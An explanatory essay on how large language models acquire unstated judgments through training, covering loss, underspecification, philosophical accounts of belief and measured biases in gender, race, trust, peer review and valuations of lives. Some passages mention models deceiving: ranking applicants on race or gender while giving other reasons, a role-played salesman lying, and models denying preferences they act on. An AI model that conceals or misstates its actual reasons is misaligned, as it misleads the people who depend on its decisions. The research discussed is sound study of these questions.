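# Unprogrammed judgments in large language models, and what it means that no one can fully explain them

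## How does a language model come to behave as it does if no one writes its rules?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by picking a probable continuation, adding it to the text and computing again. Developers get this behaviour through training, an automatic procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program predicts text well. No programmer writes the answers in advance, and when a model grades two essays, no line of its code determines which gets the higher mark.

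In ordinary software, programmers write the rules. A payroll program deducts tax at a certain rate because a programmer typed that rate, and a colleague can open the file and find the line. David Bau, a computer scientist who spent 20 years as a software engineer, says in Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?* that someone with inside knowledge can usually work out what is going on in conventional software, but that even the people who build current AI don't have that understanding of it.

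### Tokens, weights and activations

Language models handle text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. One common tokenizer, for example, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model turns each number into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, the layers update each token's list using information from the tokens before it. The list for "bat" may at first reflect both the sporting and animal meanings, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier.

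A language model computes its answers using two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are multipliers inside the layers, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every user and question. The activations are the numbers the layers compute while producing an answer, and they are different for each input.

After its last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is why the same question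 can get different answers.

### The loss

The weights start out as random numbers, and so the first predictions are worthless. To improve them, the training program needs a measure of how wrong they are. That measure is the loss: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next. For a text with T tokens to predict,

loss = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T),

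where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first of those tokens, and so on. Take the sentence "The nurse said she agreed", with each word as one token and with invented probabilities.

| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability given to it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | nurse | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The nurse | said | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The nurse said | she | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| The nurse said she | agreed | 0.02 | 3.91 |

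The last column adds up to 11.74, and dividing by four gives a loss of 2.93. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

An algorithm then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes those changes. If they raise the probability of "she" here from 0.40 to 0.60, the loss falls to 2.83. Training repeats this over trillions of predictions. Truth and fairness affect the calculation only so far as they affect which token comes next in the text.

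### How an expectation about nurses gets in

Suppose that the training text holds 100 sentences that begin "The nurse said that" and go on with a pronoun, and that the pronoun is "she" in 80 of them and "he" in 20. If the model gives "she" a probability of p and "he" the rest, its average loss on the pronoun is

−0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p).

An even-handed model, with p at 0.5, has a loss of 0.69. At p = 0.8 the loss is 0.50, and at p = 0.95 it rises again to 0.64, because the 20 sentences with "he" now add much more to it. The loss is lowest at exactly p = 0.8, so training pushes the weights towards a function that gives a probability of 0.8 to a nurse being a woman. The pronoun counts alone are enough to produce this, without a programmer writing it as a rule or any sentence in the text saying that nurses are women.

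When recent models rewrote gender-neutral passages in the tests for *ProText* (2026), they added "she" where the noun was "nurse" and "he" where it was "doctor".

The output can also be more lopsided than the training text. If the model gives "she" a probability of 80 per cent, a program that always picks the most probable token will produce "she" every time. Many programs use a milder method, a setting called temperature, which at low values makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the 80 per cent becomes 94. Sampling is only one possible source of amplification, but it is easy to overlook because it changes neither the data nor the weights.

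### The stages of training

The first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, consists of this kind of prediction on a vast collection of text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful case because its developers published the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished weights. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by training on 100 billion tokens of text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. These three steps took about 47 days for the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, and the remaining stages took about nine days.

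Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably act as an assistant. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as might appear on an exam paper. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Most commonly, each example pairs an instruction with a good reply, and the loss is the same as in pretraining. Many developers then also train the model on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a question about how to embezzle money, where the preferred reply points out that embezzling is a felony and the rejected one begins with fake expense reports.

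In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own outputs rather than from example answers. A scoring procedure rates each output, and training changes the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. The score may come from a second model trained to imitate human ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. Training reinforces whatever earned a high score, including habits its designers never had in mind.

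The last influence, the system prompt, comes after training. It is text that the developer or operator places before everything the user types, usually out of the user's sight. For Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, it ran to 1,700 words and included instructions on details as small as the length of bullet points. Jurafsky and Martin point out that prompting changes only the context and the activations, not the weights. The same weights can therefore underlie a curt grammar checker in one product and a chatty companion in another.

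### What developers write down

Developers deliberately specify a good deal about how a model should behave, through written principles, chosen examples and rules for giving rewards. Together, these make up the specification in a broad sense. The best-known written part is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document with both firm prohibitions and defaults that users may override. It settles some judgments quite precisely. For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should provide one, and it violates the spec if it demands an ethical justification first.

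OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says its main audience is people rather than the model. A document like this doesn't directly determine behavior as program code does. Training has to build its principles into the model's weights, and does so imperfectly. OpenAI concedes that no training process can cover every situation that arises in use, and that a model can give the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons" and then behave wrongly in new situations as a result.

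Developers choose the architecture, data, objective, rewards and written principles, but not the function that the weights end up computing, which maps every possible input to output probabilities. They test that function on only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

### Many functions fit the same data

Even trillions of tokens of training data do not determine which function a model learns. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, and someone who checks only the sum cannot tell 3 and 7 from 9 and 1. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Those models may behave differently on other kinds of data.

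Suppose that every nurse with a first name in the training text is called Mary or Anna, and that "she" follows each time. One function predicts the pronoun from the name, and another predicts it from the word "nurse". Both have the same loss on these sentences, so the training score could not distinguish them. But given "Nurse Peter said that", the first predicts "he" and the second predicts "she".

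D'Amour and colleagues found differences of this sort in BERT, an early language model from Google. They pretrained it five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. They then fine-tuned each of the five 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, with correlations to human ratings between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between a model's links between gender and occupation and the real share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Only some versions treated "man" and "nurse" as close to a contradiction. Accuracy was only weakly related to the strength of the stereotype, so a model could do the task well without it.

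*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports the same effect in models newer than BERT. Yang and Park trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seed. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and never gave their coordinates. The final losses all fell within a 5 per cent band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to compute angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities either all inside the Americas or all outside them, while the test examples mixed the two. Test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Pretraining loss was little help in picking out the 15 models that generalised well, since only two of them were among the 27 with the lowest loss.

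These are toy models, and the problem may be less serious in larger ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models with different seeds drift apart and then converge again late in training, while those of smaller models never reconverge. This is somewhat reassuring, but models that make similar predictions on familiar text can still behave differently elsewhere. When Yang and Park trained a poor model to imitate the predictions of a good one, the two agreed more often on the next token, but the poor model still failed the mixed examples.

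### Grown or made?

Developers often say that they grow their models. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, borrows a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah, that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". The developer sets the conditions, and the exact structure emerges by itself. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University compares a model to a tomato plant, which people can water and weed around without knowing how it works.

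The image is right about control, as the cognitive scientist Sean Trott grants in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, but he objects that it doesn't convey what people fail to understand, or why. Also, unlike a tomato seed, which carries the plan of a tomato, a model's random starting weights contain nothing about nurses. That content comes from text that people selected and rewards that people designed. Ettinger and colleagues drew their pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion, and repeated documents that they rated as higher in quality. Other developers filter out text that a program has labelled as toxic, and such programs flag harmless writing in African American English. Any decision of this kind can shift a ratio like the 80 to 20 above, even if no one was thinking about nurses.

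Yet even when a model's training data and methods are all public, knowing them is not enough to predict how it will behave. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four successive versions of the smaller Olmo 3 model write short narratives about workers whose gender the prompt did not specify. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after training on preferred replies and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The base model needed a differently worded prompt, which may account for part of the first increase, but the later versions all received the same one. Female words outnumber male ones by only 7.7 per cent in the fine-tuning data, too few to explain the shift, and most of the 15 occupations in the study appear there mainly with men. The base model's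 stereotypes about which jobs are men's and which are women's persisted through all three stages.

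## What counts as an implicit judgment in a language model?

Olmo 3 wrote about women more often after each stage of its training. Saying that no one programmed it to do this could mean that no one wrote a rule requiring it, that no one intended the result, or that no one knew about it. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

### Unwritten, unintended and unknown

A model's behavior can be intended and known even if no one wrote a rule for it. Developers never write out the rules of English for a chatbot, but they want it to write grammatical English and know that it does. Unwritten behavior can also be specified through examples, as when developers fine-tune a model on thousands of polite replies without writing a rule for politeness.

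A written rule can have a result no one intended. Suppose a company's system prompt tells a model to favour job applicants who stayed with one employer for a long time. Applicants who moved often because they were married to soldiers will then rank lower, although whoever wrote the rule never thought of them.

Probably no developer wanted a language model to associate nurses with women, but researchers have known about this association since at least 2020, when D'Amour and colleagues measured it in BERT. A company that releases a model with the same stereotype today may not intend it, but has reason to expect it.

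Surprises can also be welcome. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) recount how a researcher went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run. For a long time the model had seemed only to memorise its examples, and then it abruptly began to get new ones right. Researchers want models to do this, but no one knew the ability could arrive so late.

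Of the three conditions (no one wrote the tendency, no one intended it, and no one knows about it), only the third can change. The first two are facts about the model's history, but the third stops being true once someone makes the right measurement.

A tendency can be stable and unintended without being a judgment. A kitchen scale that always reads two grams heavy has such a tendency, but no one would say it makes judgments. Philosophers disagree about what else a judgment requires. They mostly write about belief, but much of their argument also applies to rating and preferring. For example, Schwitzgebel (2012) intends his account in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* to cover hating jazz and trusting a friend as well as belief.

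### A pattern of choice

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing plaid dungarees are hideous is just being disposed to say so when asked, to refuse to wear them, to think less of a friend's taste if the friend wears them, and so on. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but her extraversion consists in how she acts and reacts, so a creature with a very different brain would be just as extraverted if it acted and reacted the same way.

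His main argument is that people care what others believe because they care what others will do, feel and infer. Someone choosing a birthday present wants to know whether her friend would wear the dungarees, and how the friend's mind works internally matters only so far as it supports the answer.

Schwitzgebel's full account of belief includes conscious experience, but for machines he defines a substitute, belief*, that leaves it out. A language model has a belief* if it reliably gives the same answer, uses it where it bears on other questions, rarely contradicts it, draws the obvious inferences and keeps to it until new evidence comes in. ChatGPT 4.5, a model from early 2025, had no belief* about whether waffles are better than eggs, because it sometimes chose waffles and sometimes eggs, and it reversed itself. Models of that period met the conditions well enough to have a belief* that Paris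 is the capital of France.

Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps an observer predict its behavior. For example, someone playing against a chess program does better by assuming that it wants to protect its queen than by tracing its code. For Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of this approach, this predictive success justifies talk of beliefs and desires. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the idea to language models. In their definition, which Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and acts on them rationally. One objection is that this makes beliefs too easy to have. Lederman and Mahowald accept that even very simple creatures could have them.

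Smolin and Wilder based an experiment on the definition. They gave language models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the hidden werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. They asked 16 questions about every case, some about how likely something was and others about what to do. Then they looked for a single degree of belief per case, between 0 and 1, that would account for all 16 answers.

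Several of the questions posed the same problem in different words. Suppose that a bet wins r points if an event happens and loses one point if it does not. At probability p, the expected gain is

rp − (1 − p),

which is positive only when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). With r at 2, a model that wants points should take the bet whenever it considers the event more than one-third likely. It should make the same choices when told to act above a probability of 33 per cent, or told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

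For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the answers predicted the rest well. It put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions also remained accurate for framings and subject areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting their statistical model. Weak models were much less predictable, and their confidence often had to be higher for them to make the same choice when it was presented as a bet. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything.

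### A state inside the model

One reason for such scepticism is that different inner processes can produce the same answers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. The model might rely on race or gender but give other reasons, and an employer who saw only its recommendations and stated reasons might never find out.

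Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model, because its behaviour is nearly all text and it cannot collect the winnings from a bet. But researchers can read and alter every number inside the model, which they cannot do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine the output.

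To count as an implicit judgment, an internal state would have to meet four requirements, each to a greater or lesser degree. It must be accurate on questions whose answers the model ought to know. It must be coherent, giving the same verdict on equivalent sentences such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It must be uniform, working the same way for the locations of cities as for the sizes of numbers, and the model must actually use it.

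Researchers can easily mistake some other internal state for an implicit judgment. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes, small separate programs that read a model's activations, to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes scored well, but none of the sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth itself.

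Accuracy is a hard requirement to apply to judgments of worth, because there is no answer key for which of two essays is better. Coherence, uniformity and use are easier to apply.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that only evidence from behaviour can show whether an internal state is a belief, a desire or an intention. This makes it difficult to identify implicit judgments by examining a model's internals alone. For instance, a state that responds to gaps in a job history might count against the applicant or merely register the dates. The internal and behavioural evidence may also differ in strength. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find a good case that models have internal representations, but leave open whether they have robust dispositions to act.

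### Whose judgment is it?

The judgments discussed so far, if they are judgments, would be the model's own. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, suggest instead that a chatbot plays characters. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, explain the idea with Hamlet, who kills Polonius because he mistakes him for Claudius. The audience can attribute this mistake to Hamlet without attributing it to the actor. Likewise, if a chatbot told to overcharge for used cars lies about their value, the intention to deceive belongs, on this view, to the salesman it plays.

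This lets people use ordinary psychological words without ascribing human traits to a program. It also helps explain some odd outputs. When asked what made it anxious, a GPT model described its heart racing and its palms sweating at the thought of public speaking, a plausible answer for a nervous human character but false of the model itself. In a related account, the persona selection model, later training favours one character, the helpful assistant.

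Berger and Dung set out a reply by the philosopher David Chalmers. Actors eventually leave the stage, but if a model never dropped its character, we could predict nothing more by calling its behaviour role play than by calling it the model's own. The model would then have the character's attitudes, at least in the interpretationist's sense. How persistent the character has to be is an open question. Examining the model's internal states may not settle whether the attitudes are its own either, because a state that resembles a belief could be the model's representation of what its character believes.

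Smolin and Wilder found some evidence that a model's belief can belong partly to a particular stretch of text rather than to the weights. They had two models reason about each case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability from each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from which line of reasoning the model had followed.

It makes little difference to a rejected applicant whether the low rank comes from the model itself or from a recruiter the model is playing. The distinction matters more to someone trying to change the ranking, because a new system prompt may remove one character's judgment but not a judgment that all the characters share.

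### The form of judgment without the substance

Bender and colleagues (2021) called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that repeat patterns of linguistic form without meaning anything by them. They warned about people's tendency "to impute meaning where there is none" (quoted in ACM Queue). On this view, the reader makes the judgment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the outputs could have literal meaning only if certain intentions lay behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that writes "unreliable" next to a newspaper's name has not said that the newspaper is unreliable.

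Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of verdict in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*. They gave six models, all since superseded, the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites. Each model had to label every site as reliable or unreliable, place it politically and supply keywords to explain its rating. The instructions did not define "reliable". Loru and colleagues compared the models' ratings with those of NewsGuard, an organisation that assesses news sites against explicit criteria. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the sites as reliable and 1,098 as unreliable.

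The models correctly identified between 85 and 97 per cent of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32 per cent of them and Llama 4 Maverick 35 per cent. The models also wrongly rejected right-leaning sites more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suspect that the cause is training text in which extremist rhetoric and misinformation occur together, rather than a partisan preference.

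The models needed surprisingly little information to judge a site. Given only its web address, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 on a 0-to-1 accuracy scale, compared with 0.86 when given the homepage text. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with only the address and 0.79 with the text. Much of each verdict could therefore have come from associations already in the model's weights.

Loru and colleagues then had 50 people and a group of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash assess Italian news sites by the same procedure. Each participant chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both groups put factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured transparency about ownership, which people often ranked last, while people gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. Both groups assessed 27 of the same sites. Of those that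 the people rated as reliable, the agents rated 77 per cent as unreliable.

Loru and colleagues conclude that the models substitute plausibility for verification, which they call "epistemia". One of the researchers behind the term wrote in Scientific American that a model correlates where a human judges.

The experiments show that people and models gave weight to different criteria. They are weaker evidence that only the people were judging, because Loru and colleagues did not directly observe how either group reasoned. The researchers assume, based on earlier work in psychology, that people weigh content. But the people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's, and the agents' use of ownership as a criterion was closer to what professional fact-checkers do. People also rely on an outlet's name, as when a media critic sees a familiar tabloid's address and forms an opinion before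 reading the article.

Herrmann and Levinstein object more generally to inferring how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution favoured humans for leaving descendants rather than for having true beliefs, but people still track the truth on many matters because it helps them survive and reproduce. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text might learn to evaluate things because doing so improves its predictions. Beckmann and Queloz point to a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers amplified the feature, the model described itself as the bridge, which is hard to explain if the model only counts which words occur together.

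Beckmann and Queloz also accept that the same models contain shallow word associations alongside such features. The deflationary description may therefore fit some of a model's verdicts but not others, so each tendency needs separate testing.

### Four tests on a ranking of job applicants

Suppose an employer asks a model to rank applicants for an accounting job by suitability, and notices that applicants with employment gaps keep ranking near the bottom. The instructions do not mention gaps. Four tests would help show whether this is an implicit judgment. The figures below are invented.

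The employer first tests whether the model's preference stays the same when the prompt is reworded. She makes 100 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one of each pair has a two-year gap, and the model prefers the unbroken CV in 80 of them. Tossing a coin would give about 50 and almost never 80. She then swaps the order of the CVs, changes the layout and replaces "most suitable" with "whom would you hire?". If the figure stays near 80, the model is responding to the gap. If it drops to 50 or reverses, the model has no real view about gaps, just as ChatGPT 4.5 had none about waffles. To satisfy a role-play theorist, she should also vary the system prompt to see whether the preference survives a change of character.

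She then tests whether the preference extends to new cases, such as nurses and drivers, CVs in other languages, and gaps that a reader can notice only by comparing dates. If the preference appears only when a CV contains the word "unemployed", the model may be reacting to the word, as a deflationist would expect. New cases also help show what the judgment is about. If the model overlooks two years spent writing a novel but penalises two years with no stated activity, it may be marking down idleness rather than gaps as such. Most dispositionalists and interpretationists would already count a tendency that passes both tests as an implicit judgment.

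A representationalist would also want to find something inside the model that plays a causal role in the judgment. The matched pairs show that a gap lowers an applicant's rank, but not how. The model might treat the gap as lost experience or as a sign that the applicant is a mother, and those are very different problems for the employer. Researchers with access to the activations could look for a feature that responds to motherhood, suppress it and run the same 100 pairs again. If the model now ranked the unbroken CV higher in only 55 pairs, most of the effect would seem to run through that feature. If nothing changed, they might only have suppressed the wrong feature.

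The last test is whether the judgment differs from the model's own account of it. The employer asks the model how it ranks applicants and whether gaps count. If the answer is that gaps count against people, the judgment is not implicit. If the answer lists only skills and experience, the judgment is implicit and the model's account of it is wrong. This test determines whether a judgment is implicit, while the other three bear on whether there is a judgment at all.

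People show the same mismatch. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but act as if they thought otherwise. He regards them as in-between cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it.

A mismatch in a model need not involve deception. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models choose settings for a compiler, the software that translates program code for a machine, and explain their choices. The choices worked 31 percentage points more often than the explanations were right. When the models tuned a machine-learning program, their diagnoses were right 30 points more often than their changes worked. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so the employer could not tell from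 a coherent answer whether gaps had affected the ranking.

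## Which unstated judgments have been measured in models?

Researchers have tested real models in much the same way as the employer, by changing one detail of a case and checking whether the answer changes. They have mostly looked for stereotypes and political leanings, but also for the standards models use to decide whom to trust, explain why scientific papers succeed and weigh human lives.

### Stereotypes in models that pass bias tests

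GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, did well on the usual tests of social bias. In one of them, the model reads about people from different groups and is asked a question that the text leaves open, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, didn't work hard enough to keep their job. GPT-4 correctly answered in 98 per cent of cases that it lacked the information.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that such tests catch only blatant bias. Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to detect subtler bias in people by measuring how quickly someone sorts words into categories. Bai and colleagues adapted the test for language models. They gave a model two labels, such as the names Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half about home and half about the office. The model had to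 write one of the labels after each word.

Their bias score for such a reply is

bias = (home words given to Julia ÷ all words given to Julia) + (office words given to Ben ÷ all words given to Ben) − 1.

Suppose the list has eight words of each kind. The model gives Julia six home words and three office words, which leaves Ben with two home and five office words. The score is 6/9 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.38. An even split of both kinds would score 0, a perfectly stereotyped reply would score 1, and a perfectly reversed one would score −1.

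In one reply, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". It assigned "girl" five humanities subjects along with biology and chemistry, and "boy" five sciences along with philosophy and history, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. When the labels were "white" and "black", it put all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", which gave the highest possible score.

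Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias on 19 of them. The larger models tended to have higher bias scores. Not every association was hostile; the models linked gay people with positive words.

To find out whether such associations affect decisions, Bai and colleagues had models write short profiles of two people and then divide two tasks between them. When a young married couple, Julia and Ben, were to lead workshops on weddings and management, GPT-4 tended to give Julia the weddings. It also tended to recommend applicants with African, Asian, Hispanic and Arabic names for clerical work and applicants with Caucasian names for supervisory jobs. Decisions were biased on 19 of the 21 stereotypes too, though less strongly than the word lists. When GPT-4 did the word-list and decision tasks in one prompt, each additional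 point of bias on the word lists was associated with 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. Bai and colleagues had closely matched the content of these two tasks, so the link may be weaker in ordinary use.

GPT-4 was much less biased when it assessed one candidate at a time and answered yes or no. An employer may therefore get more stereotyping by asking a model to compare applicants than by asking about each one separately.

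The word test has no option for "neither", so a model without any association would have to choose arbitrarily, perhaps by favouring whichever label came first. Bai and colleagues shuffled the labels and the words, so arbitrary choices should average out near zero. The test is good evidence that an association exists and of its direction, but weaker evidence of how much the association matters when a model can answer freely.

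Hofmann and colleagues found a similar split in 2024, in models that are now several generations old. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) reports that those models described African Americans in flattering terms, such as "passionate" and "intelligent", when race was the explicit topic, but showed prejudice when dialect was the only cue to race. Bai and colleagues found biases like GPT-4's in its successor, GPT-4o, though they did not study dialect.

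### Whom do models trust?

More recent models still treat people differently by group, at least when money is involved. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to make decisions that depend on trusting someone. The models rated a senior manager, set the size of a business loan or a donation, and decided how many days to travel with a guide and how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The descriptions varied the person's age, gender and religion, and whether they were high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity. Lerman and Dover ran 43,200 simulations and gave the same scenarios to 1,000 people.

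The prompts did not say how much each trait should count, yet the traits predicted the models' decisions better than they predicted people's. Describing the manager as highly competent raised the manager's rating by an average of 3.58 points among the models and 1.57 among people. For loans, the correlation between competence and the amount lent was 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.18 for people. People also tended to see a competent person as kind and honest, whereas the models judged the three traits more independently. With the other traits held equal, most of the models even lent less to the kinder business owner.

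Most of the models also recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman. Describing the borrower as Jewish added between about $2,000 and $14,000, depending on the model, and being 60 rather than 20 increased a donation by as much as $1,700. People's decisions showed weaker and less consistent effects. The models' preferences appeared mainly when they were handing out money. Group membership made little difference to how most of them rated managers or chose babysitters, so it would be too broad to say that the models trust men more.

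Lerman and Dover accept that other wordings might have given somewhat different results. They also compared repeated runs of a single model with single answers from many people, who would naturally vary more, so the design may explain part of the contrast with people.

### Unwritten rules in peer review

People also judge by rules they don't state, and a model trained on their writing may learn them. In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules in peer review, where researchers score and comment on each other's papers. They collected scores and comments for 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, mostly in computer science.

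Bao and colleagues first asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, what makes one paper look stronger than another, and collected 5,000 answers without showing it any papers. Next they showed it summaries of 50 pairs of papers in which one had scored much higher than the other, and asked for five possible reasons. The model then checked each reason against thousands of other pairs. They took 50 of the pairs that no reason had explained, asked for five new reasons, and repeated the process. After four rounds, they had 20 reasons that covered 97 per cent of the pairs.

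The model's explanations of real scores differed greatly from its general statements about good science. The table compares the five reasons that gained most in importance with the five that lost most.

| | Model's answers without papers | Model's explanations of real scores | Reviewers' comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five biggest gains, such as storytelling | 15% | 61% | 21% |
| Five biggest losses, such as rigour | 68% | 17% | 50% |

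The qualities reviewers mentioned had a correlation of 0.49 with the answers the model gave without seeing papers, but −0.14 with its explanations of the scores. The qualities reviewers openly praised or criticised accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation in their scores. Bao and colleagues conclude that reviewers reward papers that tell a good story and have a clear place in the literature, but avoid saying so. They found similar patterns with other models and with another 5,000 pairs.

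The study's evidence that the model applies criteria it doesn't volunteer is stronger than its evidence that reviewers do. Papers with better science may also be better written, so storytelling could go along with high scores without causing them. The procedure also required each round of reasons to differ from the earlier ones, so less conventional reasons were bound to appear once the model had already given rigour and originality. A pair counted as covered if any one of 20 reasons fitted it, which makes 97 per cent less impressive than it sounds.

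### From choices to a scale of values

If a model's preferences are more than a collection of separate habits, they should be consistent with each other. For instance, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of possible events, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They repeatedly made a model choose between two events, presenting each pair in both orders.

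They then fitted a utility to each event, which is a number for how much the model favours it. Because models don't always choose the same way, each event x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average utility one point higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent of the time.

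A single scale of this kind predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' activations. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

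The most widely discussed results concern human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives there:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Comparing two curves gives an exchange rate. Suppose that a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and that b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, the same as about ten American lives, since ln 10 is about 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues calculated roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o. They also found that the model would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They note that the same model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

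The exchange rates depend heavily on the shape of the curves. If a were 0.5 for both countries in the example, the same gap of 2.3 would give a rate of about 100 to one. A ranking of countries can therefore be fairly reliable even when the exchange rates are not.

### What happens when the question changes?

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on wording. They translated the questions into seven languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and put long passages of code before the questions. GPT-4o's rankings remained highly correlated across these versions, as did GPT-4o mini's.

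But all of these versions forced the model to choose. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales that differed only in whether they had a neutral midpoint. The model favoured some countries over others when there was no midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair when there was one.

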